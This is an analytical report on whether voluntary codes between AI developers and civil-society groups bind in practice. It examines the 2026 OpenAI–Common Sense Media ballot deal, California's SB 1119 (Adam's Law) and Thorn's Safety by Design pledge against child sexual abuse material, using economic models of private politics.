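# Negotiated agreements between AI developers and civil-society groups: do voluntary codes bind in practice?

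## What a negotiated code is and when a promise binds

A negotiated code is a written set of commitments that a company and an outside party have agreed on. In artificial intelligence, the most important companies are the frontier developers, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. The outside party is often a civil-society group, a non-governmental non-profit that speaks for consumers, children, workers or the public. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, dropped their rival California ballot measures on chatbots and agreed to back a single text (Common Sense Media, 2026). No law obliges a company to make such a promise, which raises the question of what would make the company keep it once doing so becomes expensive.

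A company's own policy is not a negotiated code, because the company alone writes it and can change it. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, call such promises unilateral commitments, in which firms set both the targets and the rules for checking them. They cite an inventory of 88 collective environmental commitments of this kind worldwide. These typically set qualitative goals and did not provide for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

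A pledge to a government differs from a pledge to a civil-society group in what the recipient can offer in return. In 2023 seven companies adopted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which they intended to keep until regulations on the same issues came into force. De Vries (2011), in *On Coordination of Abatement*, models environmental deals in which a public authority refrains from legislating in return for a promised cut in pollution. A civil-society group can offer to end its own campaign, but it can't promise that the legislature won't act. The term "negotiated agreements" can cause confusion here because environmental economists use it for deals with public authorities, as in FEEM's *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a collection of research for policy-makers.

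A law binds companies without their consent. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires operators that let children use companion chatbots to limit each child by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), but the duties apply to operators whether or not they supported it. The January ballot deal falls between a code and a law, because two private parties agreed on the text of a draft law.

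### The parties, and how few deals have only two

The developer is normally the signatory, the party that formally accepts the commitments. The civil-society group may also sign, or may only help write the text. Often a convenor brings the parties together and drafts the text, without necessarily taking on any duty under it. A monitor checks whether the signatory keeps its commitments. The monitor can be the civil-society group, the convenor, an outside auditor or the developer itself. A regulator, a public authority with power to enforce a law, can influence a code it had no part in writing, because the parties bargain with its powers in mind.

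Strictly two-sided agreements between a frontier developer and a civil-society group are rare. One of the nearest cases concerns Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. In October 2025, after the actor Bryan Cranston objected to the misuse of performers' voices and likenesses, OpenAI agreed to work on safeguards with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and leading talent agencies, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails After Pressure*. But the joint statement had several parties, some of them commercial. SAG-AFTRA has told its members about a more clearly two-sided agreement on AI voices, but the company, Ethovox, is owned by voice actors and is not a frontier developer.

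Formal contracts between companies and non-commercial groups are uncommon outside AI too. Odziemkowska and Dorobantu (2021), in *Contracting Beyond the Market*, paired 459 indigenous communities in Canada with 98 mining firms and found 259 contracts among 5,342 possible pairs between 1999 and 2013, about one in twenty. A contract was more likely where the community had rights over the land, stood to suffer from the mine and had a record of organised protest. Such a community could hold up the project after the firm had invested in the site. No comparable count seems to exist for AI developers. Their contracts with civil-society groups may be scarce partly because a group such as a children's charity owns nothing that a developer needs in the way a mine needs land. Actors are a partial exception, since they can license or refuse the use of their own voices.

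### Why companies and groups sign

Research on bargains of this kind is called "private politics". *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) uses the term for a contest in which activists try to force a company to change its practices without relying on lawmaking or law enforcement. In 2000, for example, Greenpeace attacked Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, for using refrigerant gases that contribute to global warming in its drinks machines, and the company promised to eliminate them by the 2004 Athens Games. *Private Politics and Private Policy* (Baron, 2002) models the bargaining between activist and company that ends a boycott, and treats the settlement as a "private policy", of which a negotiated code is a written form.

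Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, reduce the company's choice to one inequality. The group makes a demand, offers a reward *r* if the company meets it and threatens a harm *h* if the company refuses. Writing π for profit, the company concedes only if

π(new practice) + *r* ≥ π(old practice) − *h*

so it gives way when the change costs no more than the reward and the avoided harm put together. The reward may be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise not to target the company again. The harm may be a boycott, damage to the brand or the attention of politicians. For an AI developer, lawsuits, ballot fights and the risk of a stricter law belong in the same term. In California each of the rival measures provided that the one with the most "yes" votes would win, as CalMatters (2026) reported, so each side risked losing outright to the other's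 text. Baron and Diermeier liken a campaign to extortion, since the company ends up worse off than if nobody had made the demand.

Some companies are more exposed to boycotts than others. Baron points to makers of consumer goods whose customers can switch easily, a description that fits a chatbot sold to the public better than a machine tool. When Greenpeace campaigned in 1995 against Shell's plan to sink an oil-storage platform in the North Sea, sales at Shell's German filling stations fell by 20 to 30 per cent, and Shell gave in. This memorable success is a misleading guide to boycotts in general, most of which Baron thinks probably fail. He also finds the studies of their effect on share prices largely inconclusive.

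A company can also make a concession before any campaign starts. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, an early concession that satisfies the group amounts to less than half of what the group would demand in a full campaign. But unless the group can commit to stopping there, it can accept the concession and campaign anyway, so the company gains nothing by conceding early. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A promise from one group also does not restrain other groups. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, reported in March that it had joined a coalition urging OpenAI to withdraw the California measure that Common Sense Media had agreed to support two months earlier.

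A company that concedes also worries about hold-outs, the competitors that do not sign. They avoid the cost of compliance, so the signatory has good reason to want them to sign too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, over the bank's lending to damaging projects, Citigroup's chief executive offered to telephone Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to do the same, and the group accepted.

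The prospect of legislation changes the motives of both companies and activists. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a company that could face public regulation regulates itself to prevent it, while activists start and continue boycotts to make it more likely. The published version adds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. A group that signs a code may therefore delay a law it would have preferred. A legal backstop is a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if the code fails or a company stays out. A company has more reason to sign when it expects such a backstop.

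Groups often settle for a promise because they have already tried the legislature. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology interests had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and that the governor vetoed it in October 2025. Baron and Diermeier quote the Rainforest Action Network's director on the same experience: "Companies were more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures were." Settling early also saves time and money. The network expected a campaign to last three to five years and to cost a million dollars a year, out of an annual budget of 2 to 2.5 million, so an early settlement freed it to pursue its next target. A settlement can also bring access. SAG-AFTRA's talks with OpenAI gave the union a part in designing safeguards that it could otherwise only have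 criticised from outside.

### Binding in law and binding in practice

A promise binds in law if a court, an arbitrator or a regulator can order the company to perform it or can impose a penalty for breach. It binds in practice if it changes what the company does when keeping it is costly. A contract may have little practical effect if nobody can afford to sue on it, while a company may honour a statement with no contract behind it for fear of losing customers. A promise labelled "voluntary" may also be legally enforceable. In a commentary on the White House pledge published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, BBB National Programs argued that America's consumer-protection authorities could enforce the pledge as a representation made in commerce. BBB National Programs favours self-regulation, so it has an interest in voluntary promises appearing reliable.

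Compliance is evidence of a binding promise only when keeping the promise is costly. Börkey and Lévêque describe many industry programmes as built on "no regrets" measures, pollution cuts that pay for themselves by saving energy and raw materials. A firm that makes such cuts keeps its promise but would have made them anyway. High compliance can therefore mean only that the signatories promised little. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* judged the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches "often questionable". Bryden (2012), in a review of voluntary agreements for British public-health policy, found that some of the most effective were the least voluntary, with high costs for staying out and sanctions for breaches.

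### Five design choices

Codes differ in how precise the text is, who monitors compliance, who has standing, what consequences follow a breach, and how easily a signatory can leave.

Precision affects all the rest, because nobody can detect or punish the breach of a promise that almost any conduct would satisfy. In the White House text, for example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". By contrast, a parent with a clock could test the one-hour limit in Adam's Law. A precise promise also specifies which products and years it covers.

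A code's monitor may be the developer itself, a body the developer pays, or an outsider. What the monitor can see matters as much as who it is. A user can notice that a chatbot lacks parental controls, but only someone with access to internal records can tell whether the developer ran a safety test before release.

Standing is the legal right to bring a claim over a particular breach. A group does not get standing merely by helping to write the code. If the code leaves enforcement to a public official, the group can complain to the official but then has to wait for the official to act.

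The consequences of a breach can range from a day of bad press to expulsion from an association, damages or a fine. Penalties are weaker in practice than on paper when the people entitled to impose them are reluctant to do so.

Exit is the signatory's power to leave the agreement or to rewrite its own commitment. A code can limit exit by requiring notice, a fixed term, or the other party's consent. The White House text has none of these, only the companies' statement of how long they "intend" the commitments to last.

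The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1984 and spread to more than thirty countries, shows how much the design of a code can differ between countries. Börkey and Lévêque compare the Canadian and French versions. Canada's industry adopted six codes of practice, and from 1993 a team of four, two of them from outside the industry, assessed each plant. The trade association could expel a company that failed to comply, though it had never done so by 1998, and a breach could count against a company in a court case over pollution. In France the codes were recommendations, companies reported on themselves and expulsion was the only sanction. Börkey and Lévêque expected the French version to have little effect, and the monitoring data of the time seemed to support this. Even the Canadian assessors checked only whether plants followed the codes, not how much they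 emitted. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of design, because Canada's industry faced consumer boycotts and the threat of new legislation, while France's did not. Börkey and Lévêque give that pressure the most weight.

### When a company keeps its promise

A company that looks only to its own costs will keep a promise when

cost of keeping it < chance that a breach is found × loss if it is found

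As an invented example, suppose a developer has promised outside safety tests before every release, and testing its next model would cause a delay costing 50 million dollars. If anyone catches the developer skipping the tests, it will lose 100 million in penalties and lost customers. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 20 million, so the developer saves 30 million on average by breaking the promise. If a better monitor raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected loss rises to 60 million, and keeping the promise is cheaper by 10 million. Breaking the promise saves money on average only if the chance of detection is below 50 per cent.

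A larger penalty can make up for weak monitoring, but it has to be much larger. If only 20 per cent of breaches are detected, the loss would have to exceed 250 million for the promise to hold. Large penalties are also not always imposed; the Canadian chemical association, for example, could expel members but never did.

The 10-million margin at 60 per cent is also thin. If a hold-out is about to launch a competing model, and the same delay would therefore cost 80 million, the developer will break its promise. Easy exit also weakens the promise. If leaving the code costs the developer only 10 million in bad publicity, it will leave rather than accept a 50-million delay, however good the monitor is. These figures are invented too, but in general, keeping a promise has to cost the developer less than leaving the code and less than the expected cost of cheating.

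In Baron and Diermeier's model, the company accepts the demand and changes its practice in a single step. A developer that signs a code, however, promises now and must keep that promise later, over many releases. By then, the ballot deadline may have passed and the group may have spent its money on another campaign. The threat that led the developer to sign helps ensure that it keeps its promise only if the group can renew the threat.

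The condition leaves out a good deal, including the influence of employees and habit. Employees who joined a company partly because of its promises may resist a breach, resign over it or talk to journalists, and each of these gives the company more reason to keep its promises. Habit also makes promises harder to break, because once a team has built a test into its release routine, somebody has to defend a decision to drop it.

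Reputation with future partners could add to the 100 million in the example if the developer expects to bargain with the same groups for years. Baron and Diermeier point out that activists find it easier than most firms to build a reputation for doing what they say, because activists run many campaigns while most firms rarely face one. A developer that expects to negotiate only once has less reputation to protect. Trust between particular people can partly make up for this, but GO Lab's *Relational contracting*, a guide to agreements that rely on trust more than on detailed terms, warns that staff turnover sets such trust back. New executives may feel little obligation to keep a promise that their predecessors would have honoured.

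## OpenAI and Common Sense Media in California

The deal that OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced on 9 January 2026 was a promise to campaign together for a law, so it was not a code of conduct. In Common Sense Media's announcement, OpenAI supports the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act but does not commit to following the Act's rules if the bill fails. The children's charter that OpenAI has signed is closer to a code. The California deal still matters here because one developer and one civil-society group agreed between themselves on the wording of detailed rules, and each then had to rely on the other to carry out the plan.

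### A veto and two ballot measures

In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored Assembly Bill 1064, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that did not meet basic safety requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, and Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign by the industry in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). In a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Bauer-Kahan singled out OpenAI, complaining that less than a day after the lobbying succeeded, the company had said it would allow erotica for verified adults.

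Newsom did sign a milder chatbot bill that October, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires providers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Common Sense Media wanted more and proposed a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, which revived much of the vetoed bill and, according to CalMatters, added a ban on smartphones in schools.

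OpenAI responded with its own initiative. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* records that Thomas Hiltachk, a lawyer acting for the company, filed it on 5 December 2025. It largely repeated SB 243, so it would have added little to OpenAI's existing legal obligations. It was useful to the company because both measures contained a winner-takes-all rule. Voters who wanted safer chatbots might well have voted for both, and if the milder measure had received more votes, the stricter one would have failed even with majority support. Critics called the filing manipulative. Common Sense Media also had reason to fear the cost of a contested campaign, since in 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies had spent 200 million dollars on a successful California initiative about their drivers' employment status.

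### What each side gave up in the merged text

The two sides filed their joint text on 8 January. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said his group had written it. The version that the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk submitted to the attorney general, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), is legally an amendment to OpenAI's December initiative. Both descriptions can be true, since Common Sense Media could have drafted the text that OpenAI's lawyer then filed.

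Common Sense Media gave up the school phone ban, which had little to do with AI developers. It made a much larger concession in giving up a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. On a strict reading, that ban could have kept everyone under 18 off ChatGPT, because a chatbot that writes erotica for adults is capable of it whoever is using it. The merged text lets children use such a product but requires the company to control what they see. Providers must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" against sexual content unsuitable for a child's age. They must also take measures against romantic role-play, but only where it includes sexually explicit content, instructs the child to engage in sexual conduct or materially interferes with real relationships. The January announcement omitted these qualifications and described the measure as preventing chatbots from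 simulating romantic relationships.

Families lost the chance to sue over the new duties. The merged text gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce them, with penalties of up to 1,000 dollars per violation, or 10,000 dollars for wilful misconduct or false information. People injured by a breach of the older SB 243 rules could still sue for their actual damages or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever was more. A child could also bring an individual claim under other state laws, for instance over a death or an injury.

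The group kept three things that OpenAI's December measure had lacked:

- Providers would have to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings where they could not tell.
- An independent auditor would examine each provider every year, at the provider's expense, and the provider would send the report to the attorney general.
- Providers could not serve children advertising based on their activity across other companies' sites and services, and those covered by California's main privacy law could not sell or share children's data without a parent's consent.

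OpenAI therefore conceded a good deal compared with its own draft. The concessions were still less burdensome for it than the original Common Sense Media measure, mainly because teenagers could keep using its product.

### What held the two sides to the bargain

The filed text of the measure amends only the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary statute. Ballotpedia therefore puts the requirement at 546,651 valid signatures, five per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Early coverage made the measure look harder to pass than it was. CalMatters reported that it would amend the state constitution and needed 874,641 signatures, and Padilla also objected to putting the rules in the constitution. The larger figure is eight per cent of the same vote, the threshold for a constitutional amendment, so CalMatters probably got the number wrong because it had mistaken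 the type of measure.

Even the smaller number of signatures was a demanding target in the time available. The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February, and officials had to finish verifying signatures by 25 June. California's secretary of state suggested that campaigns submit theirs by 17 April for the quicker random-sample check. The suggested date for a full count, 12 January, had already passed. To meet the April date, the campaign had 66 days and needed an average of more than 8,000 valid signatures a day.

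Common Sense Media was under more time pressure than OpenAI. The group had dropped its own initiative, and OpenAI's had taken 67 days from filing to clearance. If the partnership had collapsed in mid-February and the group had filed a replacement, a wait of the same length would have pushed clearance to late April, after the suggested date. From mid-February on, Common Sense Media could threaten OpenAI with bad publicity or a fight in the legislature, but hardly with a rival measure in November 2026.

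OpenAI's side also had legal control over whether the measure went forward. Hiltachk's covering letter lists him as its proponent, and in California only the proponents can withdraw an initiative before it qualifies for the ballot. OpenAI couldn't quietly weaken the text once the state had cleared it for circulation, but it could stop pursuing the measure. The company therefore had an easy exit that Common Sense Media had no power to block.

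OpenAI mostly staked money and reputation. It reportedly pledged at least 10 million dollars to the campaign, which is about 18 dollars for each signature required, or a twentieth of what the gig-work companies spent in 2020. A pledge shows that a company is serious, but it binds the company less than money already spent, because the company keeps whatever remains if it abandons the campaign early. Reputation may have mattered more. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important to the company's "societal license to be able to operate". At the time OpenAI faced several lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' delusions or suicides, so a public break with a well-known children's group would have been damaging.

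If voters had passed the measure, the legislature could have amended it without returning to them by a two-thirds vote of each house with the governor's signature, provided that the changes were "consistent with and further the purposes" of the measure. The two-thirds requirement would have protected Common Sense Media if OpenAI later campaigned to weaken the law, and OpenAI if a bare majority wanted to make it stricter. In California, an initiative without such a clause can be changed only with voters' approval, so the measure was more flexible than that default but much more rigid than an ordinary statute.

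### The critics' case

On 4 February, eight representatives of child-safety and technology-accountability groups wrote to the chairs of four legislative committees, asking them to scrutinise the measure closely and listing eight objections to it (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, was more pointed in an interview reported in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. His first alarm was that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out advocates who had been lobbying together for strong laws. Agreements of this kind generally raise the question of whom a single group speaks for, and it mattered in practice here because the excluded groups had no part in choosing which demands to drop.

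Bennett also found the opening position odd, because he would have expected advocates to propose something very strong and then use it to bargain in the legislature. Common Sense Media had compromised before that bargaining began. He suspected that the two-thirds rule attracted OpenAI because it would make later tightening difficult. Other advocates guessed that the company feared an Australian-style ban on social media for under-16s. Nobody outside the company can easily test either theory, and both are compatible with Lehane's explanation about trust.

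The objection best supported by the measure's text concerns its definition of "severe harm" as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Providers would have had to assess and reduce only the risks of such harm, so a chatbot that left a child severely depressed but physically uninjured could have fallen outside this central duty. Bennett and colleagues overstated the objection when they wrote that the measure's protections applied only to severe harms. The rules on advertising, eating disorders and emotional manipulation did not depend on the definition.

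Some of their other claims are weaker. The measure required a warning to parents where there is "a material risk that the child will suffer severe harm", but they wrote that parents would be warned only if the system determined that a child "will" suffer such harm, which would demand near certainty. They said that the public could not see the audits, but only the full reports would have been confidential; a high-level summary of each had to appear in a public registry within 90 days. They also argued that OpenAI, as a non-profit, probably escaped the limits on selling children's data, which applied only to businesses under California's privacy law. That exemption looks doubtful, because California and Delaware had by then agreed to let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a form of for-profit company.

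Their reading of the class-action clause is harder to judge. The text says that the attorney general's exclusive power does not stop a child from suing under other laws "in an individual capacity and not as a class representative". It doesn't explicitly forbid class actions, but a defendant could argue that it implicitly bars them by preserving only individual suits. Such a bar could save a company with millions of young users a great deal of money.

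Common Sense Media told KQED that the measure would be the strongest and most comprehensive youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer the objections individually. Steyer's broader defence was that he was willing to use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted. After the veto, a measure that OpenAI funded may have looked better than a stricter one that it would spend money to oppose. OpenAI didn't respond to the letter in time for the report.

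The sponsors paused the measure in February but did not withdraw it, so the argument continued. By March, EPIC had joined a coalition that asked OpenAI, which controlled the filing, to withdraw the measure. Critics saw the paused measure as a threat to lawmakers, because OpenAI could restart the signature drive if they wrote a bill it disliked. The threat was plausible in March, but it weakened as the April date for handing in signatures approached, and for the 2026 ballot it was over by 25 June. It might therefore have influenced the early drafts of a bill, but it cannot easily explain amendments that legislators made in August.

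### From the initiative to Adam's Law

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, one week after the state cleared the initiative. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it 39–0 in May and that the Assembly amended it on 17 and 28 August and passed it on 31 August. Two of the four committee chairs who received the critics' letter, Bauer-Kahan and Ash Kalra, became co-authors. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI.

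The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, has much of the initiative's structure and several of its phrases. The main differences are these:

| | Merged initiative | SB 1119 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms that companies must assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive privacy intrusions, illegal discrimination |
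| Who enforces the new duties | Attorney general only | Public prosecutors and, for some duties, harmed children or their parents |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1,000 per violation; $10,000 if wilful or for false information | $5,000 per affected child if negligent; $15,000 if intentional |
| Audits | Every year, with the report sent to the attorney general | First by 2029, then every two years and before riskier updates, with a summary sent to the attorney general |
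| Use of the chatbot | Parents can set time limits | One hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits |
| Romantic role-play | Measures required in three situations | Measures required against any simulated romantic interest in a child |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of each house | Ordinary majority |

The statute is much stricter on liability. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages, legal costs and a court order. They can sue over breaches of the rules on crisis response, protective design, default settings, AI notices and harmful outputs, but not over a missing audit or an unlawful advertisement, which only prosecutors can pursue. A claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress, and a purely financial loss must exceed $1,000. Private plaintiffs cannot use the state's Unfair Competition Law to enforce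 the Act, a limit partly carried over from the initiative.

How penalties are counted may matter as much as their size to a company weighing the cost of compliance against the expected loss from a breach. Suppose a company negligently runs its chatbot without a proper crisis protocol, affecting 10,000 children in California. Under SB 1119, the maximum penalty is $50 million. Under the initiative, it would have been $10 million if a court treated each child as a separate violation, but $1,000 if it treated the missing protocol as a single violation.

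The audit rules, however, are weaker in SB 1119 than in the initiative. The initiative would have required annual audits of every provider, with the reports going automatically to the attorney general. SB 1119 requires a first audit of existing products by 1 January 2029 and another every two years, plus one before any substantial update for which the company's own assessment shows an increased risk to children. The company must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and post a high-level version online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the report itself only "for cause", and the company may redact trade secrets and private details. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

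The statute contains two alternative audit sections. Which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. If it does not, Adam's Law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors directly. In both versions, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

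SB 1119 requires each company to give outsiders a way to report child-safety problems to it, as the initiative would have done. The attorney general must open a public complaints channel by 2028. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. That helps a family that later goes to court. Neither SB 1119 nor the initiative requires the company to report such an event to the attorney general without being asked.

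The statute is arguably weaker on crisis warnings. Its requirement applies when the company determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, a higher threshold than the initiative's "material risk". The company may then either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline.

Common Sense Media could not have sued under either text, though it had negotiated one of them. The initiative would, however, have let the attorney general share specific audit information with child-safety organisations that were developing standards or educational material. SB 1119 has no equivalent provision. Its only requirement about such organisations is that companies describe any they consulted when designing new evaluations.

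Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, so nobody can yet say whether companies comply with them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with built-in protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026, before the legislature had finished with the bill. The launch could reflect the January deal, the expected law, the lawsuits or the company's own plans, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

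### How the developers shaped the law

Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, worked on the bill with Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. A person familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but would not say which points had caused them. OpenAI said its role was to educate policymakers about how its models work and how they differ from social media. A spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in not appearing to have written the law.

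Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also reportedly tried to lobby Newsom directly before the final vote. Gizmodo found it unclear whether he had any part in changes to the bill, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken in the week in question. OpenAI declared its support on 31 August, three days after the last amendments and shortly before the legislature passed the bill. The timing is consistent with OpenAI waiting to see the final text, but it doesn't show that the company asked for those amendments.

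CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter from the state chamber of commerce and other business groups, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The letter nonetheless praised the bill for keeping the subject in the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", and contrasted this with the ballot proposals. Business groups and the critics of the January deal thus had a similar objection to the initiative, which had been negotiated without them.

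The statute's definition of "operator" gives Anthropic, which bars users under 18, a large but incomplete exemption. Forlini writes that the company used this ban in the talks to escape the bill's duties. A company that bars children is exempt from the duties on risk assessment, default settings, crisis response for children, advertising and audits. It must still determine users' ages by the methods the law prescribes, or else apply the child protections to everyone. It must also publish a description of how it does so, and prosecutors can penalise it if it fails. The National Law Review reads the provision the same way. Any company that excludes children qualifies, so OpenAI could use the exemption too, but it would lose its teenage users.

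OpenAI has left open the possibility of further changes to the law. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented the company's backing as a continuation of its earlier commitments on teenagers. In her letter to Newsom, however, she wrote that implementation would offer opportunities to "improve key provisions". Because the law is an ordinary statute, amendments need only a simple majority in each house, whether OpenAI seeks them or groups that want a stricter law do. Bennett had objected that the initiative would restrict the legislature, and that restriction would also have made it harder for OpenAI to change the text.

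### Common Sense Media's support and its finances

Common Sense Media's support for SB 1119 is less clear than OpenAI's. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* says that the group responded positively to the law, but the statement it quotes from Steyer praises AB 1709, a different law about addictive features on social media. The group apparently wasn't the bill's formal sponsor either. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists only "Author", meaning Padilla, where it would name an outside sponsor. OpenAI's August statement said that SB 1119 built on, among other things, the company's work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

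Financial ties between OpenAI and Common Sense Media could cast doubt on their independence from each other. The January announcement mentions no payment from OpenAI to the group, and the reported 10 million dollars was for the ballot campaign, not a grant to the group. But a press release about a ballot measure need not list an organisation's donors, so the omission doesn't rule out financial ties. A grant would not prove that money had influenced the agreement, but it would give the group something to lose by criticising OpenAI later.

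## Thorn's pledge on child sexual abuse material

In the California deal, OpenAI promised to campaign for rules on chatbots. In April 2024, it and nine other companies had already promised to follow the "Safety by Design" principles for generative AI, which are meant to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or to harm children sexually in other ways. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology for detecting CSAM, convened the companies with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on social problems connected with technology.

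The pledge is a code negotiated among many parties. According to Thorn (2024), the two non-profits wrote the underlying paper with "select participating companies", so some signatories helped set the standard they would later report against. All Tech Is Human said at the launch that Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn led the working group. Every company accepted the same principles, so the pledge is further from a two-sided deal than the California agreement was.

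The first ten signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July 2024. Three of the eleven are small specialists. Civitai hosts image models that its users upload, Invoke offers image-generation software, and Metaphysic made AI video for film studios. The most notable company missing from the list is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list, nor is Black Forest Labs, which supplied Mistral AI's image generator.

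### What the companies promised at each stage

While developing a model, a company has to keep CSAM out of the training data, remove any it finds and report confirmed cases to the authorities. Even without CSAM in its training data, a model can produce abuse images by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. The company therefore has to test for this ability throughout development, within the limits of the law, and use the results to make the model safer. It must also develop ways to mark or recognise AI-made pictures, because police looking for a child in danger lose time on images of children who do not exist.

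When it releases a model, the company has to block abusive requests and results and give users a way to report problems. It must assess whether its own models can produce abuse images before hosting them, and minimize its hosting of other people's models that generate such images. It should also "endeavor" to publish its child safety measures in the model's documentation.

Once the model is in use, the company has to remove models built to produce CSAM from its platforms and search results, along with "nudifying" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It must also remove CSAM from its platforms, update its safeguards and keep studying how offenders misuse its products.

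Much of the pledge is loosely worded. On marking images, for example, companies promise to deploy solutions "such as considering" watermarks, "as technically feasible". The principles set no deadlines, pass marks for tests or penalties for a breach. The underlying paper recommends more detailed measures, but a company could sign the principles without committing to those.

### What criminal law already required

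American federal law already made it a crime to produce, distribute or knowingly possess CSAM. It also required online providers to report any apparent CSAM they knew about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police, but it did not require them to search for it. The promise to report therefore added little for an American company. The promise to search added a good deal, because a company that searches will find material that it then has to report.

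The pledge also went beyond the law by requiring safety tests, image marking, child-safety documentation and checks on hosted models. But Meta told Thorn that federal law forbids anyone to create CSAM, even to test a safety system, so a company cannot ask its model for illegal images and count how often it produces them. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the pledge's first year, called for partnerships between companies and public bodies that would make such testing lawful.

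### Who checks the promises

Thorn collects the companies' reports but does not audit them. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every signatory report quarterly. Only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, according to Portnoff, who wrote the first progress report. The other eight, including every frontier developer in the group, agreed to report once a year.

*Safety by Design*, the first annual report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), describes two ways of meeting the obligation. A company could give Thorn a link to a report it had already published, or it could answer a survey about its actions and their measurable results. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn list the gaps between what they had promised and what they said they had done. There are such lists for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers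 have to find the gaps in those four companies' accounts themselves. Even the lists rely on what the companies told Thorn, which disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the data.

The reporting promise has already weakened. Civitai announced in 2024 that it would publish updates every three months. After three quarterly rounds and the annual report, Thorn (2025) moved to yearly reporting "for all companies who choose to participate", which suggests that reporting is optional even though the companies had agreed to it. The annual report covers the year to April 2025 and came out that October. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026), published in August, doesn't mention a second annual report, but on the same timetable it would not have been due until about October 2026.

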